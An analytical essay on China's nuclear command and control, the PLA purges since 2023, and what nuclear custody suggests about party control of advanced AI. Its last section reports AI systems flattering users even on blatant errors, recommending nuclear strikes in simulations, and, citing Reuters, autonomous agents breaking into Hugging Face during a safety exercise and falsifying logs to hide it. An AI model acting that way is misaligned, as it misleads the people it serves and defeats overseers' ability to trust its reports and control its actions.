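Under a strict reading of no first use, China may fire only after a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory. The army's network for detecting nuclear explosions fits this reading. Under a looser reading, launching nuclear weapons counts as using them, so China can fire while the enemy's weapons are still in the air.

Chinese official texts don't rule out either keeping missiles armed or arming them only in a crisis. In April 2026 the government told a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty that it would mount a "resolute counterstrike" if the country "suffers a nuclear attack", which could mean that missiles are on the way or that they have already hit. The same document says that the forces normally keep a "moderate level of alert" and raise it on the commission's order when China is under nuclear threat. This fits arming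 missiles in a crisis better than keeping them armed.

The looser reading depends on the warning being correct. If the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war and break its own policy, even though its leaders believed they were retaliating. Under the strict reading, the leadership can't make this mistake, but China has to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating.

PLA texts increasingly stress speed. The government's 2015 white paper on military strategy gave priority to early warning and rapid response. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* calls for fast reaction and for land-based missiles on high alert, but says very little about false alarms. In 2025 the National Defense University praised the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for removing security measures that had slowed down command and control. Richter and Tom treat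 this as a sign that speed is taking priority over safety. The measures may only have been a cumbersome log-in or encryption procedure, but the university evidently thought removing them deserved praise.

The doubters have been less direct. A writer in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, argued against automatic retaliation in 2021, citing false alarms in 1980 and in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. His argument rules out letting a machine fire by itself, but not giving a general five minutes to act on a machine's warning. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, went further in 2024. Criticising President Biden's nuclear posture, he wrote that raising readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom see this as an indirect criticism of China's own plans. They may be right, since a Chinese officer who disagreed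 with those plans would be much safer criticising Washington.

In November 2024 Xi and Biden publicly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China has been less willing to build the contacts that could help a human check an alarm. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, it suspended arms-control consultations with the United States in April 2024. It did give Washington advance notice of a missile test that September, and it has an agreement with Russia to exchange notice of some launches. In a crisis, the most useful way to check a doubtful warning may be to call the supposed attacker, though this works only if someone answers and the caller believes what they say.

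It would be reckless for China to rely on launch on warning every day, with a new warning system that gives officers a combined verdict they cannot break down into its sources. Launch on warning is less dangerous as an option that the leadership uses only after raising the alert, because leaders will already be near their command posts and paying attention. But false alarms are most believable in a crisis, and a leader who expects an attack may be more easily convinced that one has begun.

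### What could replace the mountain

The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* describes a missile force that the leadership originally built only to deliver the weapons, so storing warheads separately came naturally. Once a brigade holds armed missiles, the party needs another way to stop it from using them without authorization. A technical lock is the obvious replacement. It works best in silos, where buried cables can carry a code to the crew, and least well in submarines. Locks are the safeguard that matters most to a faster force, but there is less public evidence about China's locks than about its other safeguards.

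Headquarters could also help keep the decision in Beijing by sending orders straight to launch crews, which would be the only practical method if it had just minutes to act. But a crew would then have only the authentication code to show that an order was genuine. Like a lock, this arrangement protects the party from a rebellious brigade but does little to stop a general close to the centre who can issue what looks like a proper order.

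The leadership can also limit how many weapons it exposes in this way. The Pentagon's 2024 report described part of the force as being at heightened readiness and the rest as being in peacetime status, with launchers, missiles and warheads kept separately. Some brigades take turns at "high alert duty", in which one battalion prepares to launch quickly. If all 100 loaded silos and one submarine carried a single warhead on each missile, about 112 warheads, or 18 per cent of the stockpile, would be ready for use, not counting any mobile missiles on duty. Base 67 and the regional stores could still hold most of the rest.

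The six-stage alert sequence is designed for a gradual approach to war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, designated Base commanders receive the authority to launch only at the fourth stage, and must still wait for the commission's formal order. At the fifth, a preparatory order tells crews when and how to prepare to fire. Silos on launch-on-warning duty would have to stay near the fifth stage from the start. The commission would then lose most of the separate decisions by which it now raises the force to readiness, and so most of its chances to reconsider.

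The strategic explanation accounts best for the direction of these changes. Silos, satellites and a larger arsenal arrived together, as American sensors and precise weapons made a small hidden force look less safe. China had a solid-fuelled mobile intercontinental missile by 2006 but did not rush to put it on permanent alert. This delay is weak evidence of political caution, because China would have gained much less from an alert without satellites to warn of an attack. Under the political-control explanation, leaders would accept ready warheads late, in small numbers and with new safeguards at the centre. They did accept them late, and perhaps in small numbers, but there is little evidence of new safeguards. If warheads have been kept on 100 missiles in peacetime, Cunningham's claim that leaders put control ahead of survival will be true of the past but not the present.

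If the personal explanation is right, leaders should give ready weapons first to the commanders they trust most. Outsiders know too little about the officers in charge of the silo brigades to test this directly. But the missile loading reported by the Pentagon came soon after Xi began removing the missile force's senior generals, and according to Erickson the Pentagon thinks the dismissals may be connected with fraud in building silos. A leader who depended on personal trust would hardly have chosen that moment to give the force 100 armed missiles. He might well have let it load the missiles but kept the warheads in separate underground storage.

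## Whether purging commanders strengthens or weakens party control

Xi began removing the missile force's senior generals in 2023, while the force was still preparing its new silos, and he has since removed most of the CMC, which gives the force its orders. Each removal tests Mao's principle, because the army has to hand over one of its own leaders when the party asks, and as far as outsiders know, it has never refused. But the purges have left only one officer on the CMC besides Xi, and Beijing does not appear to have announced who now commands the Rocket Force. Xi clearly controls his generals in peacetime, but it is less clear how well he would control the weapons in a crisis, when he would need accurate reports and advice from people who understand those weapons.

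### The removals since 2023

On 31 July 2023 Xi appointed two outsiders to lead the Rocket Force. Caixin's *China Appoints New Leadership for Missile Force* (2023) reported that he had promoted both the commander, Wang Houbin, and the political commissar, Xu Xisheng, to the rank of general. Wang had been a deputy commander of the navy, and Xu came from the Southern Theatre Command. The South China Morning Post's *China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief* described the change as unusually sweeping. It cited unnamed military sources who said that investigators were examining the previous commander, Li Yuchao, and other senior officers. The party later confirmed that Li had been purged.

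Replacing the commander and the commissar at once makes sense if Xi distrusted the whole headquarters. The two are supposed to watch each other, but that check fails if they commit fraud together. Newcomers had no old friends in the force to protect, but they also had less experience. Wang, for example, had spent his career as a naval aviator and staff officer, according to *VADM/General Wang Houbin* (Erickson 2025).

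Wang held his post for about two years. On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party and the army had expelled him and eight other senior officers for what it called severe violations of party discipline and serious duty-related crimes. The China Maritime Studies Institute (2025), part of the US Naval War College, notes that one of the nine was Miao Hua, who had run the CMC's Political Work Department. That department oversees the commissars, so those expelled included the men who had been responsible for the army's loyalty and for its missiles. He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman, also lost his post in 2025. Six days after the announcement, the party gave that post to Zhang Shengmin, the army's chief corruption investigator.

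In late January 2026 the purge reached Zhang Youxia, the CMC's senior vice chairman and China's highest-ranking officer, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. Xinhua announced their expulsion from the party and the military on 21 September, after the Politburo had approved the commission's reports on both cases (*Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). At the end of October the Central Committee ratified the expulsion of 33 officials, including Zhang. Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members elected in 2022 attended, the highest rate of absence since Mao's death, according to *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* (2026).

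Retirement did not protect earlier leaders. Wei Fenghe commanded the missile force before he became defence minister. In May 2026 a military court sentenced him and his successor as minister, Li Shangfu, to death with a two-year reprieve (Gokce 2026, *China's 2 ex-defense chiefs given suspended death sentence over graft*). The sentences will become life imprisonment without parole.

The best count of the whole campaign is in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By February 2026, Lin and colleagues had found 36 generals and lieutenant generals Xi had officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged. The Rocket Force suffered most, and all four of its past commanders are among the 36. The second figure is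 less certain, because Lin and colleagues infer a possible purge when an officer misses a meeting he should have attended. Wang Qiang, then head of the Central Theatre Command, went missing and later reappeared. But the inference is often right. The October expulsions included former leaders of three theatre commands, whose removal the party had not confirmed in February.

### Who is left in the chain of command

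The CMC had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin. *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, notes that the October meeting filled none of the vacant seats. The meeting promoted Zhang to the Politburo, which had no other military member, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*

AFP's *China promotes Rocket Force general after graft purge* (2025) identified Zhang as a general of the nuclear force when he became vice chairman. But Lin and colleagues say he has little operational experience, since he made his name investigating other officers. His successor as head of military discipline, Zhang Shuguang, became a full general in July 2026 alongside the air force commander, according to Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026).

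It is harder to establish who commands the Rocket Force. In 2023 Xi announced Wang's appointment and promoted him in public. More than a year after Wang's expulsion, there seems to have been no such ceremony for a successor, and the officers Xi promoted to general in December 2025 and July 2026 went to other posts. A lieutenant general is most likely running the force in an acting role. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control*, published by an Australian policy institute in July, found that deputies were filling many senior vacancies across the army.

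A gap in command probably matters more in the Rocket Force than in the army or air force. China's theatre commands now run operations, while service heads mainly handle administration, training and developing their forces. But the Rocket Force's headquarters also relays nuclear orders and manages warhead transfers.

| Link in the nuclear chain | Removed since 2022 | In charge in early November 2026 |
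|---|---|---|
| **Central Military Commission** | Five of the seven members chosen in 2022 | Xi and Zhang Shengmin |
| **Joint Operations Command Center** | Two leaders purged or possibly purged | Not known |
| **Rocket Force headquarters** | Two commanders in succession, along with deputies and commissars | No commander publicly announced |
| **Missile Bases, including Base 67** | Not known | Not known |

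The last row is blank partly because Lin and colleagues count only generals and lieutenant generals, and most officers at the Bases rank lower. Outsiders can therefore see the purge at the top of the chain but not among the people who hold the warheads. Xi may have left those people alone or replaced many of them without foreigners noticing.

### Charges and rumours

Chinese official notices are reliable about who has been purged but much less reliable about why. The court convicted Wei of taking bribes, and Li Shangfu of both taking and paying them. The defence ministry accused all nine officers expelled in October 2025 of corruption involving especially large sums. Erickson thinks corruption is seldom the full explanation, and Wang's case shows why. He was a navy officer with two years in the missile force, and he could have faced the same charge for taking bribes there, for something investigators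 found in his earlier career, or for failing at the job.

The charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu were more political. In January the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, accused them of fuelling problems that threatened the party's "absolute leadership over the armed forces". It also wrote that they had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman, in effect accusing them of breaking the chairman responsibility system. In September the official charges were disloyalty, taking an enormous amount of money and helping others win promotion, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026), which added that the case had gone to military prosecutors. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) also listed dereliction of duty.

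The reports of faulty silo lids come from American intelligence and the Pentagon, as does the suggestion that fraud in building silos led to some of the dismissals. Lin and colleagues, working from open sources, say that a major factor was an investigation into corrupt procurement going back to the Rocket Force's formation. None of the Chinese charges above mentions a missile or a silo, but Beijing would have good reason to leave out such a detail, so the omission is weak evidence for or against the American claim. The claim fits the timing of the purge, but the intelligence behind it is secret.

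Press reports about leaked nuclear secrets have much weaker support. AP's account of the official charges against Zhang Youxia contains nothing about secrets. The party could be hiding such a charge, but that possibility isn't evidence that the reports are true.

Theft by commanders could mean that weapons fail when the leadership orders their use, while disloyalty could have let somebody other than Xi use them or keep him from using them. The party's notices combine the two charges so routinely that outsiders cannot tell which one worried Xi.

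### The case that command is working

A general who expects to be arrested has a strong reason to use whatever power he holds. Warlords in Mao's time who faced that threat marched their troops to another province or joined the other side. Li Yuchao and Wang Houbin commanded far more destructive forces, but neither is reported to have tried to use them to bargain. Zhang Youxia seemed harder to remove, because his family had close ties with Xi's father and he outranked every other officer. He lost his post without any public sign of trouble.

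The party says the purges succeeded. On 30 October Zhang Fuhai, a senior official of its discipline commission, told reporters that the leadership had "eliminated serious hidden dangers within the Party, the state and the military", according to *China ruling party says it 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled*, a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Zhang is not impartial, since his commission ran part of the campaign, but his limited claim is plausible. A missile force whose leaders sold contracts and posts was dangerous, and removing them was the obvious first step to repairing it.

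Lin and colleagues provide more independent support. They found that the bureaucracy still issued, passed down and carried out orders, and that the purges had not significantly disrupted normal operations. China's military activity around Taiwan, near Japan and in the South China Sea increased overall in 2025, although many of the commanders were gone. Wang commanded the missile force during its best-known demonstration of a silo-style launch, in December 2024. The party expelled him ten months later, so the force could evidently perform well under a commander Xi would soon consider unfit.

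All this fits the political-control explanation, in which leaders can replace commanders without loosening custody of the weapons. It fits the personal explanation less well. Of the 35 officers whom Xi himself promoted to full general or admiral from 2020 onwards, 32 appear to have come under investigation, and Lin and colleagues list 29 (83 per cent) as purged or potentially purged. If control of nuclear weapons depended mainly on choosing the right people, it should have broken down somewhere by now, and there is no sign that it has.

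This is less of a victory for rules over persons than it looks. A general who sells promotions isn't necessarily a rebel. He depends on his post for his income and has much to lose from a mutiny, so the officers Xi purged may have posed little risk of mutiny, which matters most in a custodian of nuclear weapons. The absence of resistance is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only two of the four Rocket Force commanders fell while they were leading the force or soon afterwards, and investigators probably gave them no warning. Censors would also have hidden any resistance.

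### The case that control is weaker

The purges have left Xi with fewer people to tell him that he is wrong. Four-fifths of the CMC members he purged held operational posts, and Lin and colleagues point out that the commission now has no military leader from the operational side of the army. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each officer on the commission had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a mistaken order and saying so. At least one of the six officers who sat with Xi in 2022 would have done so about 88 per cent of the time. A single remaining officer would do so 30 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent if seeing his colleagues purged has made him half as likely to speak.

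The real officers were never that independent of one another or that free to disagree. The formal rules also did not let them outvote the chairman, so the purges removed informal advice more than any legal check. But a chairman deciding within minutes is likely to get only informal advice. Xi can call staff officers and engineers outside the commission, who may know more about warheads and radars than Zhang Youxia did, but a major general briefing Xi for the first time during an alarm is unlikely to contradict him.

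Fear also affects what the leadership learns when there is no crisis. An officer who reports a jammed silo lid implicates whoever approved it, perhaps including his own commander, but if he stays silent he may later be charged with dereliction. A purge makes faults easier to report for a while, because a new commander can blame them on his predecessor. After a year or two he is responsible for the faults himself, and his predecessor's fate gives him a reason to hide them. Wang's fall probably shortened this period of honesty for whoever followed him.

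Xi has made a similar complaint. In a speech given in January and published in October by the party journal *Qiushi* (*Seeking Truth*), he criticised officials for ignoring some of his instructions or carrying them out wrongly, ABC Color reports. He was speaking about a party of more than 100 million people, not about missile crews. Still, if he had complete confidence in his chain of command, he would have had little reason to publish the complaint three weeks after expelling his top general.

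The effect of purges on the chain of custody is the hardest to judge. Warhead custodians can refuse an improper request more confidently when they know the officers who normally make requests. If headquarters has an acting commander and some new staff, an unfamiliar voice or signature is no longer suspicious. Officers inside the system presumably know who is in charge even when the public does not, which reduces the risk. But they also know that their last two commanders became criminals, and that following a superior's order is no defence if the superior later turns out to be disloyal. Some may insist on confirming every unusual order with Beijing, which would improve negative control but slow down a genuine launch. Others may obey quickly so that nobody doubts their loyalty, which would weaken that control and speed up a launch.

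The accusation against Zhang Youxia is bad for party control whether or not it is true. If he did undermine the chairman's authority, the vetting system had put an unreliable man near the top of the nuclear chain of command, and it took years to discover this. If the accusation is false, Xi lost his most senior military adviser over a quarrel about influence. Lin and colleagues report speculation that Xi thought Zhang had gathered too much power, a possibility that falls somewhere between these two cases.

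The evidence suggests that the purges have strengthened Xi's hold over senior officers and lowered the risk that a general will use the weapons against him. But they have probably raised the risk that Xi himself will make a mistake with the weapons, or that faults in the nuclear force will go unreported.

### What outsiders could watch for

Large exercises provide some evidence of the purges' effects. In 2024 the PLA launched big drills around Taiwan within three to four days of an event that angered Beijing. In 2025, after Xi had purged much of the Eastern Theatre Command's leadership, it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the 2025 programme included no complex exercises involving several services. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the removal of senior planners in the Joint Staff Department, but accept that such numbers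 vary from year to year. The December drill, which followed the appointment of a new theatre commander, looked more like those of 2024, so some of the damage may be temporary.

These were conventional exercises, and purges may disrupt nuclear operations less because crews rehearse them to a fixed script. The submarine missile test of July 2026 is some evidence for this. It took place amid a fresh round of dismissals, and the head of the navy had not appeared at any publicly reported naval event since May 2025, according to Shaw, Erickson and Sharman (2026), in *Vice Admiral Zhang Zheng Likely at the Helm*. The navy still fired a missile across the Pacific and hit the intended area, according to Chinese state media, and Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25* takes the test as progress towards a more credible nuclear force at sea. But the navy could prepare for the test over months, which it could not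 do in a crisis. A nuclear exercise that the leadership called at short notice would be much better evidence, especially if the Rocket Force had to raise its alert level and disperse its launchers.

Apparent vacancies are easy to misread. In February 2026, of 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined, 11 had a confirmed holder, 23 had an acting one, and 12 appeared to be empty, with no information on the rest. Shaw and colleagues think that Beijing may have quietly put Vice Admiral Zhang Zheng in charge of the navy, in which case a post that looked vacant was filled. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) describes how foreigners identified most of the likely theatre chiefs from insignia and seating at the October meeting, but they could not tell which appointments were permanent. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs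 spotted at China’s plenum*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of a Hong Kong newspaper's report, adds that no commissar for the Southern Theatre Command was visible.

How quickly Xi fills a post and how long the appointee keeps it are better guides to whether a purge has strengthened party control than the number of vacancies. The Eastern Theatre Command waited about nine months for a new commander in 2025. In 2023 Xi publicly replaced both leaders of the Rocket Force in one day, but the force has since gone more than a year without an announced commander. If Xi soon names one, promotes him and keeps him past the party congress due in the second half of 2027, that will support the view that the purge repaired the force. If the next commander also disappears within two years, the problem is how the party chooses its missile generals or what Xi expects of them. Appointing someone from inside the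 force would also be encouraging, since it would mean Xi had found somebody there he trusted.

The silos could provide the most direct evidence, because repairs are visible from space. The covers over the Yumen silos went up in spring 2024, less than a year after Xi replaced the force's leaders. If they were there for repairs, the purge may have exposed faults that the old leadership had hidden. But satellite images show only the repairs that someone has ordered. If a field shows no work for years, its silos might be sound, or its officers might have learned not to report faults.

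## What nuclear control suggests about party control of advanced AI

The party's control of its nuclear weapons depends on officers who can recognise a proper order, refuse a false one and report honestly to Beijing. The PLA hopes that artificial intelligence (AI) can take over part of this work by sorting warning data and suggesting options to commanders. The party also wants to keep AI under its control, and its nuclear forces are its strictest model of control. China's leaders have agreed with the United States that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have said much less about what AI may do before that decision. They also supervise the companies that build AI very differently from the units that hold warheads.

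### From Lima to Shenzhen

Xi and President Biden met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An American official said at a White House briefing that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

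China had been reluctant to agree to the Lima sentence, which took more than a year to negotiate, according to a commentary in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2025). Two months earlier, 60 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI had adopted a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign, GZERO Media reported. At an earlier round of talks in Switzerland, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

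Xi gave up little by making the promise. Chinese leaders have never been known to let a general decide on a nuclear launch, so they had no reason to want a machine to do it. But neither government said which humans must be in control, what software may do before they decide, or how each side could check that the other was keeping the promise.

Talks resumed in 2026 with a wider agenda. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that many in industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Xi visited Washington in late September, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China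 Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American one announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

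Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

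The two presidents also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, does not list AI among the commitments.

The sentence from 2024 is therefore still the firmest commitment on AI and nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity but requires less of the human, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds counts as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

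The incident channel may be more useful than the wording. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had neither, but American leaders used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

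### What AI could do before the decision

PLA doctrine describes modernisation as an overlapping progression from machines to information networks to AI, and calls the last phase "intelligentisation", according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET. In an early study of what this might mean for nuclear command, *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, Kania (2019) found no unambiguous evidence that the PLA had put AI into its nuclear command system, but she found plenty of interest. The CMC's Joint Staff Department had called for intelligentised command decision-making, and researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university were publishing on how algorithms can find patterns in satellite data. She thought China might be readier than the United States to adopt new technology because it had fewer old systems to replace.

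Six years later Chinese specialists were debating the same prospect in more detail. A 2025 survey of their writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes the benefits they hope for. Warning sensors produce more data than officers can absorb in a few minutes. Software could screen the data, separate false warnings from real ones, give leaders more time and draft possible responses. These uses are compatible with the promise made in Lima, because a person would still give the order.

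According to the same survey, the specialists worry that enemies could deceive a model by working out how it weighs evidence and then choosing what to show or hide. They also say good training data is scarce. No country has ever detected a large nuclear attack on itself, so engineers have to train a warning model on simulations and on harmless events that resemble an attack.

When attacks are very rare, most alarms will be false, even from an accurate warning system. As an invented example, suppose a system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as satellite launches, and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack. It will give a false alarm about once in ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year and the system never misses one, the odds are still about 100 to one that any given alarm is false. Leaders would need to know this even when the system reported an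 attack with high confidence.

Officers have also begun to worry about models that tell them what they want to hear. An article in *PLA Daily*, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned that AI systems tend to agree with their users, even endorsing blatant errors, and that this could distort command decisions. War on the Rocks reports that some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. That claim is remarkable, but even a much less dramatic incident would show how AI can affect a decision that formally belongs to a person.

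Forged orders could threaten the party's control more directly. Chinese writers in the Jamestown survey worry that someone could fabricate video or audio of a senior leader and let a foreign intelligence service find it. Similar forgeries could deceive people in China's own chain of command, where distant commanders already follow launch preparations by video and speak to the crews. Authentication codes should defeat a forged voice, but only if officers insist on them even when the caller sounds like the chairman and demands quick action.

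The PLA has experimented with an AI as commander in computer war games. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing described this "AI commander", which had supreme authority over the virtual forces, in a paper published in a Chinese journal in May 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that the researchers had confined it to the laboratory, and attributed this limit to the principle that "the Party commands the gun" and the CMC's sole authority over the army. Here the party's doctrine restrains automation much as it restrains generals, by reserving command for the CMC.

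### Machines in place of distrusted generals

Chinese military writers seldom defend human command mainly in the party's name. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that placed the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, growing faster than the number mentioning AI, which rose from 967 to 2,513. The writers mostly made operational arguments, saying that only a commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. This kind of argument outnumbered appeals to party control by well over 20 to one.

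Lim counts phrases, which shows how often the newspaper repeats a position but not whether officers believe it. He also warns that professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA, and that an officer who defends the commander's role may be protecting his own profession from software or from politicians. Still, the wording does not specify which human must decide, and this matters to the party. A general who had broken with the leadership and launched a missile himself would satisfy every pledge about human control while committing the offence that Mao's principle is meant to prevent.

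Some analysts think that leaders who distrust their generals may turn to AI. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers in strategically important services, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. Lim summarises a similar argument that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul made in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, based on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They found that the PLA was developing prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support, and suggested that leaders hoped these would compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

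Advanced AI would appeal to party leaders because a program has no patron, does not sell promotions and cannot join a faction. It also has no career to protect, so it might report a fault that a frightened colonel would hide.

Lim thinks the plan is likely to disappoint, because many of these systems learn from reports that the same frightened officers write. At the end of 2025 the CMC issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which suggests that it knows the problem exists. Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles linking AI to data quality and related questions, with the annual count rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. None of them connected bad data to officers who lie because they fear a purge. Lim suggests that either officers do not see the connection or nobody can print it in the CMC's own newspaper. The second explanation is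 far more plausible in a censored press, though open sources cannot settle the question.

The weakness affects some parts of the nuclear force more than others. A warning system uses data from satellites and radars, not reports from officers who may fear arrest, and Lim accepts that systems trained on sensor data are much less exposed. A program that showed Xi how many silos were ready to fire would depend on what silo officers had entered. The Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia (FPRI 2025) similarly warns that subordinates who filter out bad news, combined with heavy reliance on AI, could give the leadership a false sense of readiness for a war over Taiwan.

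Larry Wortzel argues in The Washington Times (2025) that the equal rank of commanders and political commissars may hinder rapid decisions with AI. If he is right, the PLA must either accept slower decisions while the two officers reach agreement or let the commander act without the commissar, which would remove one of the party's oldest safeguards.

### How the party supervises the AI industry

China developed its nuclear weapons in a state programme, but its AI has developed mainly in private companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, finds that innovation at private firms drives most of the industry's growth. The state adds money and infrastructure, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups and a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centres. According to the Greek news site Liberal (2026), the large state companies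 under central control organised a consortium with private firms, universities and research institutes in February 2026 to speed up AI development. An agency of the State Council, China's civilian cabinet, guides the consortium.

The party supervises the internet mainly through the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which began as a "leading group" that Xi addressed in 2014. Its office is also a state agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, much as the CMC has both a party name and a state name. The agency's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt research that does not reach the public, so they regulate what chatbots tell Chinese users much more closely than what laboratories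 build.

Officials also try to shape the data used to train AI models. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese policy texts, describes the latest version of an approved collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, as a way of keeping training data "ideologically pure". The political education of soldiers is a rough military equivalent.

The party has weaker tools inside companies than in the army. Company law provides for party organisations in firms and requires firms to let them operate, but it does not give a private company's party secretary the equal say in decisions that a commissar has alongside a military commander. According to press reports, the state holds small stakes that carry a board seat in some internet companies, and officials have advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. Outsiders know little about how widely officials use either measure.

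The party's real power over firms lies in its ability to intervene when it chooses. *China convierte la inteligencia artificial en bandera ideológica*, infoLibre's Spanish version of an article from the French outlet Mediapart, describes the 2021 campaign against big technology companies. Regulators made some firms split up their businesses and stopped others from listing their shares, while others resigned themselves to keeping all their customer data in China. More recently, Beijing blocked the American company Meta from buying an AI tool with Chinese founders, TAG24 reports. These interventions were strong, but each came after a company had become large or found a buyer, whereas the warhead system is designed to stop an unauthorised act before it happens.

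### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One authority over use** | Only the top leadership can order a launch. | Regulators approve a public service, and its users then decide what to do with it. |
| **Physical custody** | Base 67 stores most warheads away from the missiles. | Companies hold their models, and some publish them. |
| **Vetted personnel** | Custodians are soldiers under commissars and party committees. | Most developers are employees of private firms. |
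| **Direct command** | Nuclear units answer to the CMC, bypassing regional commanders. | Party, state and military bodies each supervise a part. |

China has never ordered a nuclear launch in war, so its leaders can make that decision themselves. They cannot approve every use of an AI model, because people use models constantly for translation, programming and factory work. The closest AI equivalents to a nuclear launch would be a major cyberattack or the release of weapons that choose their own targets. The CMC could reserve those decisions for itself, as it does with nuclear launch orders, but it has published no such rule.

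The army can post a warhead custodian to a mountain for years and choose the people he works with, but an AI engineer can leave for a rival company, or for another country if officials let him. The party's nuclear history also shows the danger of copying its vetting too closely. When officials persecuted most of the senior scientists in the weapons programme from 1969 to 1971, they damaged the expertise that kept the weapons safe. Under similar treatment, an AI laboratory would probably lose its best people faster, because they could work elsewhere.

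Direct command is the easiest mechanism for leaders to copy, at least for military AI. The procurement requests show AI spreading through targeting, intelligence and logistics across the PLA, but the leadership could put the most dangerous systems in a separate unit under the CMC, as it did with the missile force in the 1960s. This would give it less control than it did then, because capable models would also exist outside the unit, whereas the missile force had the only missiles.

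AI also poses a problem that none of the nuclear controls address. Warheads do not act on their own, so all the party's safeguards target people who might misuse them. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Commissars can watch the engineers who run an AI system, and the party can purge them afterwards, but neither measure would stop a system that, like these agents, does something nobody asked it to do.

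### Warheads, weights and chips

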